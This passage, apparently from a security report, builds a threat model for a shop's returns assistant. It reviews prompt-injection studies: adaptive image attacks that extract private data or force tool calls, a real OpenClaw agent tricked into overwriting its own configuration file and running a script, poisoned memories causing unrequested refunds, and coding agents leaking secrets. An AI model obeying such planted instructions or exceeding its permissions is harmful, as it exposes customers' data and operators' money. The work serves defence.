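The library column overstates how well a single attempt works, because the library included wordings that the adaptive search had discovered. An attacker starting without known wordings would probably do worse.

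Private details were easier to obtain than tool calls. The adaptive search extracted them in 90% of tasks on Claude Opus 4.7 and 99% on both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the system prompt forbade disclosing them. This result supports limiting the shop's look-up tool to the signed-in customer's orders. The team also got OpenClaw, a real agent, to overwrite one of its own configuration files. Simple defences lowered the success rates unevenly.

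The number of tries mattered most on the strongest models. Half of the successful tool-call attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 took 17 rounds or more (over 500 queries). The median was 12 rounds for GPT-5.5 and one round for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A tester who stopped after 100 queries would have missed most of the successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 but found at least half of those on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The researchers placed the picture in the user role, just as the shop's harness does with the courier's delivery photos. They suspect the attack would be weaker if the picture arrived in the tool role, because developers train models to give tool results less authority, but they did not test this.

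Faint text is harder for an honest customer to notice. When the researchers faded the text until it nearly matched the page, the success rate fell from 47% to zero on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but only from 85% to 77% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did not search for wording that works when faint, so the zeros may understate the risk.

In the main tests, the attacker could try each picture with the user's actual question. To test attackers who can't do this, the researchers reused finished attacks in new conditions. Text developed against Claude Opus 4.7 triggered the tool call in 20% of tasks on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. When they moved text to a different document with a different question on the same model, it worked in 30% of tasks on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, about two-thirds of the original rates.

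The paper also states that 46% of the attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.7 carried over to Gemini 3.1 Pro, but that figure is 39% divided by Gemini's own original rate of 85%, not a share of Claude's successes. The team did not test an attacker who knows neither the model nor the question. If the two losses multiplied, such an attacker would succeed in roughly 13% of tasks on GPT-5.5 and 26% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but this is a guess.

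### Two opposite errors

A white-box test can overstate what an outsider achieves. NVIDIA's researchers had a model's weights and could make it give whatever answer they liked about a traffic light. Chen, Tsai and colleagues built their own gradient attack using three small open models, with no limit on how much the picture could change. It never worked, even on larger models from two of the same families. If the shop tested a small open model with full access to its weights and reported the success rate as its own risk, it would be focusing on the wrong attack.

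These failures apply to goals that require a long, exact output, such as a tool call, which fails if one character is wrong. Attacks with simpler goals transfer better. Jain and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which pictures optimised on public image encoders caused Google's Bard to describe them wrongly. Audio may differ too, since some altered recordings did trigger tool calls in commercial voice agents. The shop should not treat the zeros for tool calls as evidence about simpler decisions, such as whether a lamp is broken.

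A one-shot black-box test makes the opposite mistake and understates the risk. On Claude Opus 4.7, it would have produced an attack success rate of 0–6%, and the shop might reasonably have launched on that result. A patient attacker with the same access, and without the weights or any knowledge of the system prompt, reached 47%. Such a test also distorts comparisons between models. The open Qwen3-VL-32B looks as safe as Claude Opus 4.7 when tested only with plain instructions, which had a 0% success rate against both, but attackers who could adapt succeeded against Qwen3-VL-32B in every task.

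### Defences against an attacker who adapts

Nasr and colleagues found the same gap in published defences against text attacks. They attacked 12 defences, using a method chosen for each. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but most of the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

In all of these methods, the attacker repeatedly proposes inputs, scores the results, selects the most promising attempts and updates the approach. Attackers can run this loop using gradients, a language model trained by trial and error, an evolutionary search or human ingenuity. Two prompting defences, one that marks the untrusted text and one that repeats the user's request after it, let through as few as 1% of the standard attacks in a common test suite but more than 95% of the adapted ones. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the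 attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, a filter, did best among the separate detectors, but the search still succeeded against it 71% of the time.

The team assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break. They argue that if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break a defence in a day, the defence lacks the computational hardness that protects a cipher. That standard suits someone who sells a defence to thousands of customers. A shop only needs to know whether an attack on its assistant is worth the attacker's trouble, so it may assume an attacker with a smaller computing budget if it gives its reasons.

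People were better attackers than the automated search. The researchers ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries, the best single participant succeeded in 75%, and at least one person succeeded in every scenario. Nobody told the participants which defences they faced, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, which the shop's customers cannot do. The comparison is also uneven, because many people tried each scenario and the search ran once.

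Testing only with old attacks can give a team false confidence, as the results for GPT-5 Mini show. With no added defence, the standard attack never succeeded against it, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases, with a median of 58 queries. The models in this study are now old, but the more recent *BrowseSafe++* results show the same jump in success rate from fixed to adapted attacks.

### What repetition does to a small chance

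Suppose an attack works 1% of the time and each try is independent, meaning that one result has no bearing on the next. The chance that a single try fails is 0.99, and the chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 63%. In general, for a success probability *p* and *n* tries:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

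If each independent try has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and about a 95% chance in 300. If the chance per try is 0.1%, it takes about 1,000 tries to reach 63%. So a failure rate that would be excellent for ordinary software is poor against someone who can keep trying. In one of the competition's challenges, only 0.2% of submissions against GPT-5 Mini worked, but that was enough to break it.

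Real tries are not independent, so the formula is a rough guide and can be wrong in either direction, as the *BrowseSafe++* figures show. Against GPT-5.5, the fixed injections succeeded on 0.49% of tasks, from which the formula predicts 27% after 64 tries, but the adaptive attacker reached 65%. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the fixed injections succeeded on 2.05%, which predicts 73%, but the adaptive attacker reached only 31%.

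The attacker can do better than the formula predicts because he learns from each refusal, so his fortieth try is usually better than his first. He can do worse because an average hides differences between cases. If one photo in a hundred always fools the model and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1%, but a customer who sends one of the 99 a hundred times will fail every time. Sending the same file again also tends to produce much the same reply, and a filter that blocks it once will normally block it every time.

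Attack searches also often plateau. Nasr and colleagues' search usually stopped improving after 100–200 of its 800 queries. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports that most of the gains against two OpenAI open models came between the tenth and fiftieth attempt at each goal, with little benefit afterwards. Its results also suggest that limiting attempts protects strong models considerably but barely helps weak ones, which fail within the first few tries.

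The defender can also change the odds by limiting the number of tries. If a customer's twentieth claim in a week goes to a staff member instead of the model, the customer doesn't get a twenty-first independent try. But if customers share what works, the relevant number of tries may be the total for the whole group.

### A budget for the returns assistant

The threat model should not use the shop's upload limit to set the number of tries a customer can make. An attacker who knows the system prompt and the model can rent the same model from its developer, build a rough copy of the assistant and practise there, so the shop would see only the final attempt. The limit is still useful against people who don't know the model or can't be bothered to copy the assistant. If the shop accepts ten photos a day from each account, 1,600 tries would take one account 160 days, or 16 accounts ten days.

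Practice also helps a third-party attacker. A seller can't see the replies in an honest customer's session, but he can open his own account, test receipts until one works and then send it to real customers. Chen, Tsai and colleagues' results with new documents and questions suggest that a good part of this work would carry over to the customers' sessions.

Suppose the shop uses a commercial model whose weights nobody outside the developer has. Its engineers add the following entries:

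| Adversary | What he knows | Effort to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest customer | The system prompt, tools, defences and request, but not the weights | 1,600 adaptive tries for each goal on a copy, then a few on the real assistant |
| Maker of a file that a customer passes on | The same, except that he guesses the request | The same practice, then one try per customer with no replies |
| Person at the delivery address | What the shop's website says | One or two readable notices, without practice |
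| Person who can change files on the courier's site | The same as the maker of a file | The same practice, then one try in each of several hundred sessions |
| Person within earshot | Nothing | One accidental try |
| Insider or supplier | Everything, including how to avoid the checks | One change, with no need to repeat it |

The entry for the courier's site deserves the most caution. If a doctored photo has a 1% chance of succeeding in each session and the sessions are independent, 300 customers give about a 95% chance of at least one victim. If the model instead responds to the photo in much the same way each time, the attack will probably affect either no customers or a great many.

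The shop can afford 1,600 tries for a few goals. At the *SecPO* prices, a query would cost about 4 or 5 cents and a full search $60–85, although pictures may cost more than text. The shop therefore plans the full search for the two outcomes it fears most: a customer's address reaching a stranger and a refund that nobody requested. For the others it plans 200 tries, because Nasr and colleagues' searches had usually levelled off by then. The engineers note that 200 may be too few, since most of the successful image attacks on the strongest models took more.

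Nasr and colleagues did not attack systems that plan their actions before reading any untrusted content, because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the study's scenarios. Similarly, no number of tries will get a single payment above the refund tool's $100 limit, provided the code has no bug. The attacker's budget matters for decisions left to the model, such as whether a lamp is broken and what to say in a reply.

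## What it means to assume a fixed system prompt

The shop's engineers assume that a dishonest customer gets 1,600 tries on his own copy of the assistant. His results apply to the real assistant only if the two have the same system prompt, and only until the shop edits it. The first draft of the threat model covered both conditions with the words "the system prompt is fixed". Researchers make similar assumptions in their papers, but not always the same ones.

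### Five claims in one word

*ARGUS* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who plants instructions in images, video or audio and has no access to the application's internals, "such as system prompts". This assumption limits what the attacker knows. *Erase the Injected Region* (Hong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies the same kind of attack but limits what the attacker can change, assuming that he cannot modify the prompt template. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) studies jailbreaks disguised as stories, with an adversary who "cannot alter system instructions". It tests every model with its provider's default safety settings, so its results describe the models as supplied, not as a company would configure them.

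Narisetty and colleagues label the system prompt "high-integrity", meaning that the agent may trust it, and assume an attacker who knows the whole design. Chen, Tsai and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot control the system prompt, tool descriptions or chat history, but add that the attacker might well know some of these.

These sentences and the experiments that follow them depend on five claims, each of which could be true even if the others were false.

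| Claim | What it simplifies | If it is false, the measured risk is |
|---|---|---|
| **Text integrity:** the attacker cannot write to the prompt | Testers attack only through photos, messages and other ordinary channels | Too low, and for every customer at once |
| **Stability:** the prompt does not change between building an attack and using it | One test result stays valid | Too high for attacks that relied on the old wording, too low if the new wording is weaker |
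| **Knowledge:** the attacker knows the prompt, or he doesn't | Testers build attacks on the real prompt, or on a guess | Too low if he knows more than they assumed, too high if he knows less |
| **Instruction precedence:** the model follows the prompt when a file contradicts it | Rules in the prompt count as safeguards | Too low |
| **Match:** the prompt in the test is the one in the deployed application | Testers can work on a bare model | Wrong in either direction |

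Text integrity can hold at the start of an attack and fail before the end. Chen, Tsai and colleagues attacked an agent called OpenClaw, which they had connected to a public chat channel with its default settings. A stranger who at first controlled only a picture used it to make the agent overwrite a file of notes that it treats as trusted context. In a second message, the stranger asked the agent to run some code, and the altered notes let the request past the agent's security prompts. The returns assistant has no tool that edits its system prompt, but its harness saves case notes and resends them.

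Narisetty and colleagues point to a less obvious version of the same problem. FIDES, a system that labels data by how far an agent may trust it, treats unlabelled data as trusted. If a stranger's text is left unlabelled by mistake, the system therefore trusts it as much as the operator's own.

Lu and colleagues criticise defences that rely on carefully worded prompts, because an attacker who extracts the prompt once can tailor his attack to it. Yet their threat model excludes this case, since their own attacker never has the system prompt. The shop avoids this inconsistency by assuming that every adversary has read its prompt.

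*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) shows how far a test can be from the deployed application even when the attacks are real. It examines 43 attacks that people had hidden in posts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The researchers could not test them on the agents the attackers had in mind, so they gave a model a short system prompt typical of such agents and four imitation tools. They recorded the tool calls in a single response and executed none of them. An attack that needed a second step would have looked harmless, and a real operator's prompt might have contained a rule that stopped an attack that the test prompt did not.

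In that test, the researchers also ran each post with the hidden text removed, and attributed an action to the text only if the model took that action with the text and not without it. The shop could usefully do the same by running a doctored photo again with the notice blanked out. If the assistant refunds the lamp either way, the notice did not cause the refund.

None of the five threat models specifies whether the system prompt might change between when someone builds an attack and when they use it. A team that tests with only one prompt assumes the prompt won't change. A simple calculation shows what this assumption can hide.

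### One photo, several prompts

Let A(x; s) be the probability that input x causes a violation under system prompt s. The violation must be the same event under every prompt, such as "the tool paid a refund that nobody requested". If a shop instead defined a violation as breaking whatever the current prompt forbids, it could lower its violation rate just by deleting rules.

An attacker who knows the prompt chooses the input that works best under it:

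K(s) = maxₓ A(x; s)

Now suppose that he knows only which prompts are likely, and that prompt s has probability p(s). He has to commit to one input, so he chooses the one with the best average:

M = maxₓ Σₛ p(s) A(x; s)

"Worst case" can mean the attacker's or the shop's. The attacker's worst case is that he meets whichever prompt suits his input least. The best rate he can guarantee himself is

G = maxₓ minₛ A(x; s)

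The shop's worst case is that the attacker knows the prompt and it happens to be the weakest one in the set:

W = maxₛ K(s)

These quantities always fall in the same order:

G ≤ M ≤ Σₛ p(s) K(s) ≤ W

G cannot exceed M because a photo's lowest success rate over the prompts cannot exceed its average. The next quantity is the average for an attacker who learns the prompt before choosing a photo. It is at least M because he can always send the photo he would have sent anyway, and sometimes he has a better one. This average cannot exceed the largest success rate in it.

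The value for one particular prompt, K(s), can lie anywhere from G to W, so a test on a single prompt may give a higher or lower figure than M.

The numbers in this example are invented. The shop has three versions of its prompt, each used a third of the time, and an attacker has three photos.

| Photo | Plain prompt | Long prompt | Holiday prompt | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 5% |
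| Q | 10% | 50% | 3% | 21% | 3% |
| R | 30% | 35% | 25% | 30% | 25% |
| **Best photo for that column** | **60%** | **50%** | **25%** | **30%** | **25%** |

Photo R gives both the best guaranteed rate, G = 25%, and the best average, M = 30%. An attacker who always knew the prompt would average (60 + 50 + 25) / 3 = 45%, so knowing the prompt raises the average by 15 percentage points. The shop's worst case, W, is 60%.

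Suppose the shop tests only in December, with the holiday prompt. It records a risk of 25%, but in January it goes back to the plain prompt, and the risk is 60%. The recorded 25% is even lower than the 30% an attacker can achieve without knowing which prompt the shop is using.

The opposite mistake, judging a new prompt by replaying an old attack, is easier to make. An engineer finds photo P, replaces the plain prompt with the long one, tries P again and sees its success rate drop from 60% to 5%. But a customer who starts afresh against the long prompt will find photo Q, which works half the time, so the real improvement is from 60% to 50%. Replaying P measures A(x; s) for one old x, whereas the shop needs to know K(s) for the new prompt.

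Different adversaries care about different quantities. A dishonest customer who has extracted this week's prompt aims for K(s). A seller whose doctored receipt will reach customers over several months would do better with photo R, because he cannot replace the receipt each time the shop edits its prompt. Bagdasaryan and colleagues addressed a similar problem when they proposed preparing a file against a set of plausible questions, but they averaged over users' questions, not system prompts.

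No real test computes these maximums, because nobody can try every possible photo. A search finds some x whose measured success rate is at most K(s), apart from random error. This helps explain why Wang and colleagues' CrossInject attack did worse in one case with the real system prompt than with a guessed one. A perfect search could not do worse with the real prompt, since it could reuse the attack it found with the guess. The drop must come from an incomplete search or from chance.

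### The same files under different prompts

Hong and colleagues provide measured values of A(x; s), although they collected them for another purpose. They tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-Omni with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, on questions about images, recordings and videos. Each file also contained an instruction to print a random string. The instruction was a block of text at one side of an image, a spoken sentence in a recording, or an inserted clip of text in a video. They built each attack once and ran the same files against every defence.

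Two of the defences used only extra prompting. The table gives the share of cases in which the model at least partly followed the injected instruction.

| Model and medium | No added prompt | "System Prompt" defence | "Ignore Prompt" defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, images | 4.8% | 4.4% | 6.6% |
| 3B, audio | 18.4% | 10.2% | 23.7% |
| 3B, video | 29.0% | 38.2% | 29.4% |
| 7B, images | 9.4% | 12.0% | 13.4% |
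| 7B, audio | 12.4% | 15.2% | 5.5% |
| 7B, video | 18.7% | 32.8% | 39.2% |

Although both prompts were meant to protect the model, the attack success rate rose in nine of the twelve comparisons. The same "Ignore Prompt" more than halved the rate in audio on the larger model and doubled it in video. These two changes are too large to be chance, though a few of the other gaps are small enough to be. An operator who tested the prompt only on voice messages could have adopted it for every type of input, including video.

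The added text also reduced how often the larger model answered the user's real question correctly on attacked recordings, from 32% without a defence to 18% with the "System Prompt" defence.

These percentages come from fixed attacks with a harmless goal on models much weaker than the leading commercial ones, so they are of little use to the shop. The shop can still learn from the results that editing the prompt can double or halve the attack success rate, and that it is hard to predict which from the wording.

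There is otherwise little evidence on whether a hostile picture still works after the prompt changes. The transfer tests by Chen, Tsai and colleagues changed the user's request but not the system prompt. CrossInject did about as well with a guessed system prompt, but it did not rely on the picture alone. Neither study isolates the case in which an attacker optimises only a picture's pixels and the operator then edits the system prompt. Such pictures are probably more fragile than readable text, since they fail when the model changes, but the shop shouldn't count on that.

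### Whether models put the system prompt first

Developers intend the system prompt to take precedence in a conflict. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ranks an operator's instructions below OpenAI's own and above the user's. Under the 2025 version, quoted text, images and other multimodal data, file attachments and tool outputs have no authority by default, and the model should treat any instructions in them as information. Someone with authority can delegate it to a file by saying so in ordinary text. If a customer writes "please do what the attached letter asks", the letter gains only the customer's authority, so it still cannot raise the shop's refund limit.

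The rule describes the behaviour that OpenAI is aiming for. How close models come to it is a matter for measurement.

The training method behind such rankings dates from *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), in which Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI generated conversations where a lower-ranked instruction was either compatible with a higher-ranked one or contradicted it. They trained GPT-3.5 to follow the compatible instructions and to answer as if the conflicting ones were absent. This made the model more resistant to attacks, including kinds left out of training.

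Later tests were less encouraging, and they show that a model's resistance to attack is a poor basis for a rule that must never fail. Narisetty and colleagues collect several, all with text. In two standard sets, 68% and 75% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4o-mini, a newer OpenAI model with this training, although nobody had adapted them to the model. In adaptive tests of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

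For images, the closest thing to a direct test of precedence is a scenario in which Chen, Tsai and colleagues used a picture to extract private details that the system prompt told the model to withhold. The system prompt is the highest-ranked source of instructions available to the operator, and the picture had no authority, yet the attack succeeded in at least 90% of tasks on all three commercial models.

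Earlier attackers tried to persuade the model to replace the user's task with another. Chen, Tsai and colleagues found this hard to do through a picture, perhaps because models tend to treat text in images as material to read, not as orders. Their own injected text dictated how the reply should begin, so the model could comply and still answer the user. On tool calls, this change alone raised the average success rate of a single attempt from 8.7% to 31.7%. Training a model to choose between conflicting instructions may do little when the injected one doesn't appear to conflict with the user's. If the shop's test photos all contain a sentence telling the assistant to disregard its rules, they test only the kind of attack that models resist best.

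Lu and colleagues recorded the activations of two open models with about 7 billion parameters each, one for images and video and one for audio, while each processed an attacked file followed by an answer. Half of the answers obeyed the user and half obeyed the injected instruction. A simple classifier could tell the two apart from the activations with almost 100% accuracy at most layers. Lu and colleagues concluded that the models "know which instruction they are following".

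That overstates what the classifier shows. The input already contained the answers, and an answer to a question about a picture differs in many ways from a reply to an unrelated instruction, so the classifier may have picked up on those differences. The other experiment gives stronger evidence. Pushing the activations in the direction the classifier associated with obeying the user made the models follow the user more and the attacker less, and pushing the opposite way did the reverse. Too strong a push damaged the answers. A shop that uses a model through its provider's API has no access to activations, so it can only hope that the provider does something similar.

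Blocking an injected instruction is also different from ignoring it. Hong and colleagues compared what a model predicts with the injected part of a file present and with that part blanked out (a white patch, silence or black frames). If Q and S are the model's probabilities for the next token in the two cases, they measure the influence of the injection as

D = ½ [KL(Q‖S) + KL(S‖Q)]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and D is zero when the injection makes no difference. On the smaller model with audio, D was 6.26 without a defence. The ARGUS defence built by Lu and colleagues cut obedience to the injected instruction to 0.1%, but D fell only to 5.15. The instruction still disrupted the model's answers, of which 33% were correct, compared with 61% on clean recordings.

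Hong and colleagues then trained the model to match its own predictions on the blanked-out files, which is similar to answering as if the lower-ranked instruction were not there. D fell to 0.0095, the attacks never succeeded, and 60% of the answers were correct. However, the test attacks were fixed, and MetaSecAlign, another trained defence, also blocked almost all of them, although Nasr and colleagues had already broken it with adapted attacks.

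In the returns assistant, a notice beside a lamp might fail to trigger a refund but still influence the model's judgement of whether the lamp is broken. Counting only obeyed instructions would miss that influence.

### The same model in a different harness

The notation A(x; s) leaves out the harness, h, which is the software that assembles the input. A(x; s, h) would be more accurate because the harness controls which files reach the model, which role they arrive under and which tool calls run without approval. Some recent evidence suggests that the harness can matter more than the choice of model.

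Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes an experiment by the ASSET Research Group, an academic team. The attacker proposes a change to a software project, adding a picture and a configuration file that tells coding agents to rely on the picture. Human reviewers read the code but tend to skip the picture. Later, when a developer gives an agent a routine task, the agent follows the instructions in the picture, reads secret files and writes their contents into the project in disguised form.

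The team ran Claude Sonnet in three coding tools. It leaked the secrets in Cursor and Antigravity, but in Claude Code it read the same instructions and refused. Claude Code also refused with every other model the team tried. The researchers concluded that the harness affected whether secrets leaked more than the model did. Malwarebytes gives no success rates, and three tools are a small sample, but the comparison holds the model constant, which most studies don't.

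*GitInject* (2026) reports a cleaner experiment, using text. The researchers kept the model and workflow the same and placed an identical instruction either in the description of a proposed change or in a configuration file that the harness loads as authoritative. They tested two instructions on each of seven models, for 14 comparisons. In ten of them, the instruction worked from the configuration file and failed from the description. Once the harness has loaded the file from a stranger's copy of the project, the model cannot tell it from the owner's instructions, so better resistance to hostile descriptions would not help.

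The results also depended on the model. GPT-4o-mini followed both instructions wherever they appeared, while two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, resisted them even in the configuration file. The 14 comparisons exclude the two newer models because they cover only models that followed the instructions in the configuration file. With the newer models included, the route changed the outcome in 10 of 18 comparisons.

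Configuration files like this closely resemble the system prompt, but an operator who says that the system prompt is fixed may not be thinking of them. The shop's equivalents are tool descriptions and saved case notes.

The harness can also fail even when each of its decisions is sensible. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Elad Meged of Novee Security describes attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in configurations their vendors supply or recommend. One system approved a command because it looked safe and then published the output by default, and the two steps together leaked secrets. Google's system did not enforce a restriction set by the operator when the command ran. In OpenAI's, one stage wrote work to a shared folder, and the next stage treated it as trusted context. Novee sells security testing, so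 it has an interest in such findings, but Google gave its own advisory the highest severity score.

Studies of ordinary performance give a more mixed picture of how much harnesses matter. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) reports that task success changed, with the model's weights fixed, between a coding harness setting that sent the whole conversation and one that shortened old tool results as the input filled up. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* tested two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. Each model's success rates differed by no more than 8 percentage points across harnesses, and most of those differences could have been chance, although the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

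Neither study measured security, but there is reason to expect larger effects there, because a capable model can often finish a task despite an awkward harness but can't correct for one that presents a stranger's file as the owner's. An unchanged prompt file also doesn't guarantee unchanged behaviour, since the harness may shorten old results. The returns assistant could have the same system prompt for a year and still behave differently after an update that trims order records from long conversations.

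### Five entries in place of one

The shop's engineers delete "the system prompt is fixed" and write down a position on each of the claims:

1. **Text integrity.** No customer, seller or courier can edit the system prompt or the tool descriptions. This does not cover saved case notes and order fields, which several of them can influence and which the harness must label as untrusted.
2. **Stability.** The prompt will change. A test result applies to the exact text, model version and harness version that produced it, and the engineers record all three with the result.
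3. **Knowledge.** Every adversary has the current prompt. This may overstate the risk slightly.
4. **Instruction precedence.** The model usually follows the prompt when a file contradicts it, and nobody relies on this for refunds above $100, other customers' data or the recipients of email.
5. **Match.** The engineers run security tests through the real harness, with the same image resizing, roles and tools as in production and with tools that record refunds without paying them. They compare a saved test request with a saved production request before they trust the numbers.

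The shop has the most work to do on the entry on stability. The engineers do not yet have a list of everyone and everything that can change the prompt, and they have been assuming the list is short.

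## How system prompts change in deployed systems

An engineer can start that list by printing one complete system prompt from a saved request and asking who wrote each line. Besides the shop's rules, the returns assistant's prompt contains a promotions file that the harness loads each morning and that the marketing team shares with the shop's website. At the start of each conversation, the harness also adds notes that the model wrote after the same customer's earlier conversations. The data-flow map listed these notes only under the assistant and tool roles because nobody had noticed that the harness also copies them into the system prompt.

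### How software assembles a prompt

A program normally assembles a deployed system prompt from text in several places. OpenClaw, the agent that Chen, Tsai and colleagues attacked, is a good example because its documentation describes this process in detail. It runs on its owner's computer, communicates with the owner through messaging apps, and can use email, payment accounts and files. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, the software builds a new prompt each time the agent runs.

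*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that updates the files that go into its system prompt as it works. The owner can also edit these files or install new skills, which are add-on instructions and scripts, from outside sources.

| Part of OpenClaw's prompt | Who can write to it | When the model next receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in text on tools, safety and style | OpenClaw's developers | The first run after an update |
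| Text for a particular family of models | The makers of the plug-in for that model's provider | The next run on such a model |
| Time zone, computer and model name | The owner's settings and the software | The next run |
| Details about the owner | The owner and the agent | The next run |
| Instruction files on working rules, persona and tools | The owner and the agent | The next run |
| Long-term memory | The owner and the agent | The next run, or when the model looks it up |
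| Skills and tool descriptions | Whoever made the skill or tool | A list of skills at the next run, and the full text of a skill when the model opens it |

The agent appears in three rows because OpenClaw learns by editing its own files. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes these files as plain text that the agent can read, edit and extend, with nothing to compile or deploy. OpenClaw also wakes the agent about every 30 minutes, so a changed file can take effect before anyone sends another message.

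A prompt can also lose text. By default, OpenClaw shortens any of these files that exceeds 20,000 characters and limits their combined length to 60,000. An agent that keeps adding to a file might eventually push one of the owner's rules out of the prompt, although the software inserts a marker where it cuts.

OpenClaw's developers keep sample prompts and run an automatic check that flags any change in them, but even they cannot always see the final system prompt. When OpenClaw runs on top of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex can add project files, memories and its own instructions after OpenClaw has sent its part.

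### A stranger's sentence in the system prompt

Chen, Tsai and colleagues tested whether a stranger could insert text into one of these files. In their scenario, the owner has connected OpenClaw to a public channel on the chat service Discord, and the attacker is an ordinary member who can post text and pictures. To defend against such attacks, OpenClaw's system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions in outside content, and OpenClaw wraps each untrusted message in further warnings.

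The attacker wanted the agent to use its file-writing tool to overwrite a file such as TOOLS.md or AGENTS.md, both of which OpenClaw loads into its system prompt. The new text would permit something the agent was not supposed to do, such as running commands from a certain domain.

The team first built a simulation with 100 such tool calls as targets. As in the team's main tests, an attack succeeded only if the model made the exact tool call. Here the model also had to write nothing else, so that nobody in the channel would notice. With text alone, an adaptive search of 1,600 steps succeeded in 0% of cases against GPT-5.5 and 32% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team then searched for a picture to go with a simple, fixed text message designed to make what followed look as though it came from the owner. The combination succeeded in 90% of cases against GPT-5.5 and 100% against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

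Next, the team sent one of these pictures and one text message to a real OpenClaw agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the agent overwrote TOOLS.md. When the attacker then asked it to download and run a script, it did. The attacker could then have deleted the messages from the channel, and the altered file would have remained.

This reproduction is a single success, so it shows that the attack is possible on a real agent but not how often it would work. The simulation also has no result for a picture alone. The 90% and 100% figures apply only to someone who can send both text and a picture, such as a dishonest customer of the shop, and not to someone who tapes a notice beside a front door.

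The attacker's words gained authority in four steps:

1. The picture reaches the model under the user role, alongside warnings about untrusted content.
2. The model requests the file-writing tool, and the harness runs it with the agent's own permissions.
3. At the next launch, the harness loads the altered file into the system prompt.
4. The stranger asks for something the agent would normally refuse, and the system prompt now describes it as approved.

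In the third step, data becomes instructions without any decision by the model. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, a 2026 study of agents of this kind, attributes a class of attacks to storing memory and configuration as plain files with no integrity check. The harness cannot distinguish the owner's text from the stranger's, so it gives both the same authority.

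Once a planted sentence is in the system prompt, training a model to put that prompt first does not help and could do harm, since a more obedient model may follow the sentence more reliably. The *GitInject* experiments partly support this, since the route an instruction took mattered for most models but not for the two newest.

Narisetty and colleagues apply Biba's integrity model, an old security scheme, to agents. Under this model, an agent that reads less trusted data drops to that data's level of trust, and no agent may write to a level above its own. OpenClaw should therefore have lost the right to edit TOOLS.md as soon as it read a stranger's picture. Only an endorsement from a trusted channel, such as the owner approving that particular edit, can legitimately raise the level of trust.

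The same paper sensibly labels stored memory as untrusted, but it also labels the system prompt as trusted. These labels conflict in any application that loads stored memory into the system prompt, as the returns assistant does.

### Memory that outlasts the conversation

An agent's memory is easier to exploit than its instruction file, because adding to memory is routine, while overwriting an instruction file is unusual and the owner might notice it. *ZoneClaw* (2026), which proposes a defence, describes an attacker who places a claim, along with a reason to remember it, in material that the agent has to read for a legitimate task. The agent saves the claim as part of ordinary note-keeping. Days later the owner makes a harmless request, and the saved claim changes how the agent carries it out.

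Wang, Tu and colleagues measured the effect of poisoned files on a live OpenClaw agent with real connections to Gmail and the payment service Stripe. They wrote 12 scenarios with harmful outcomes, such as leaked personal data or an improper refund. They planted false content in the agent's files, then in a later session sent a prompt that could lead to the harmful action. An attack counted as successful only if the action took place, for example if Stripe confirmed the refund, and the agent had not stopped to ask for confirmation. The table gives the share of cases in which the attack succeeded.

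| Model | Nothing planted | Poisoned memory | Poisoned instruction and profile files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 83.3% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 80.8% | 63.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 44.2% | 33.1% |

The first column shows that the agents sometimes acted recklessly without any attack, but the planted content at least doubled the rate for every model. False memories worked partly by making an unauthorised payment look routine for the owner.

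The models saved 87.5–100% of the false memories and accepted 65–96% of the changes to instruction and profile files. The researchers planted this content by sending prompts to the agent, so these rates are weak evidence of how easily a stranger who can only supply a photo or a receipt could do the same. The study is better evidence of what a poisoned file does.

Wang, Tu and colleagues also instructed the agent to wait for the owner's approval before changing the files. The share of malicious changes that got through fell from 87% to 5%, but the share of legitimate changes, such as recording a refund policy, fell from 100% to between 0.5% and 13%, depending on the model. They interpret this as a conflict between safety and an agent's ability to learn. That seems too pessimistic for a business, because an agent that waits for approval is following the rule, and a legitimate change is lost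 only if nobody reviews it.

Written rules were a weaker protection. Adding safety principles to the instruction file cut the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 under poisoned memory from 89% to 55%. A checklist the agent had to complete before acting cut it to 17.5%. The checklist did much less against poisoned skills, where the rate was still 64%, because a skill's script can run without the model reading its code.

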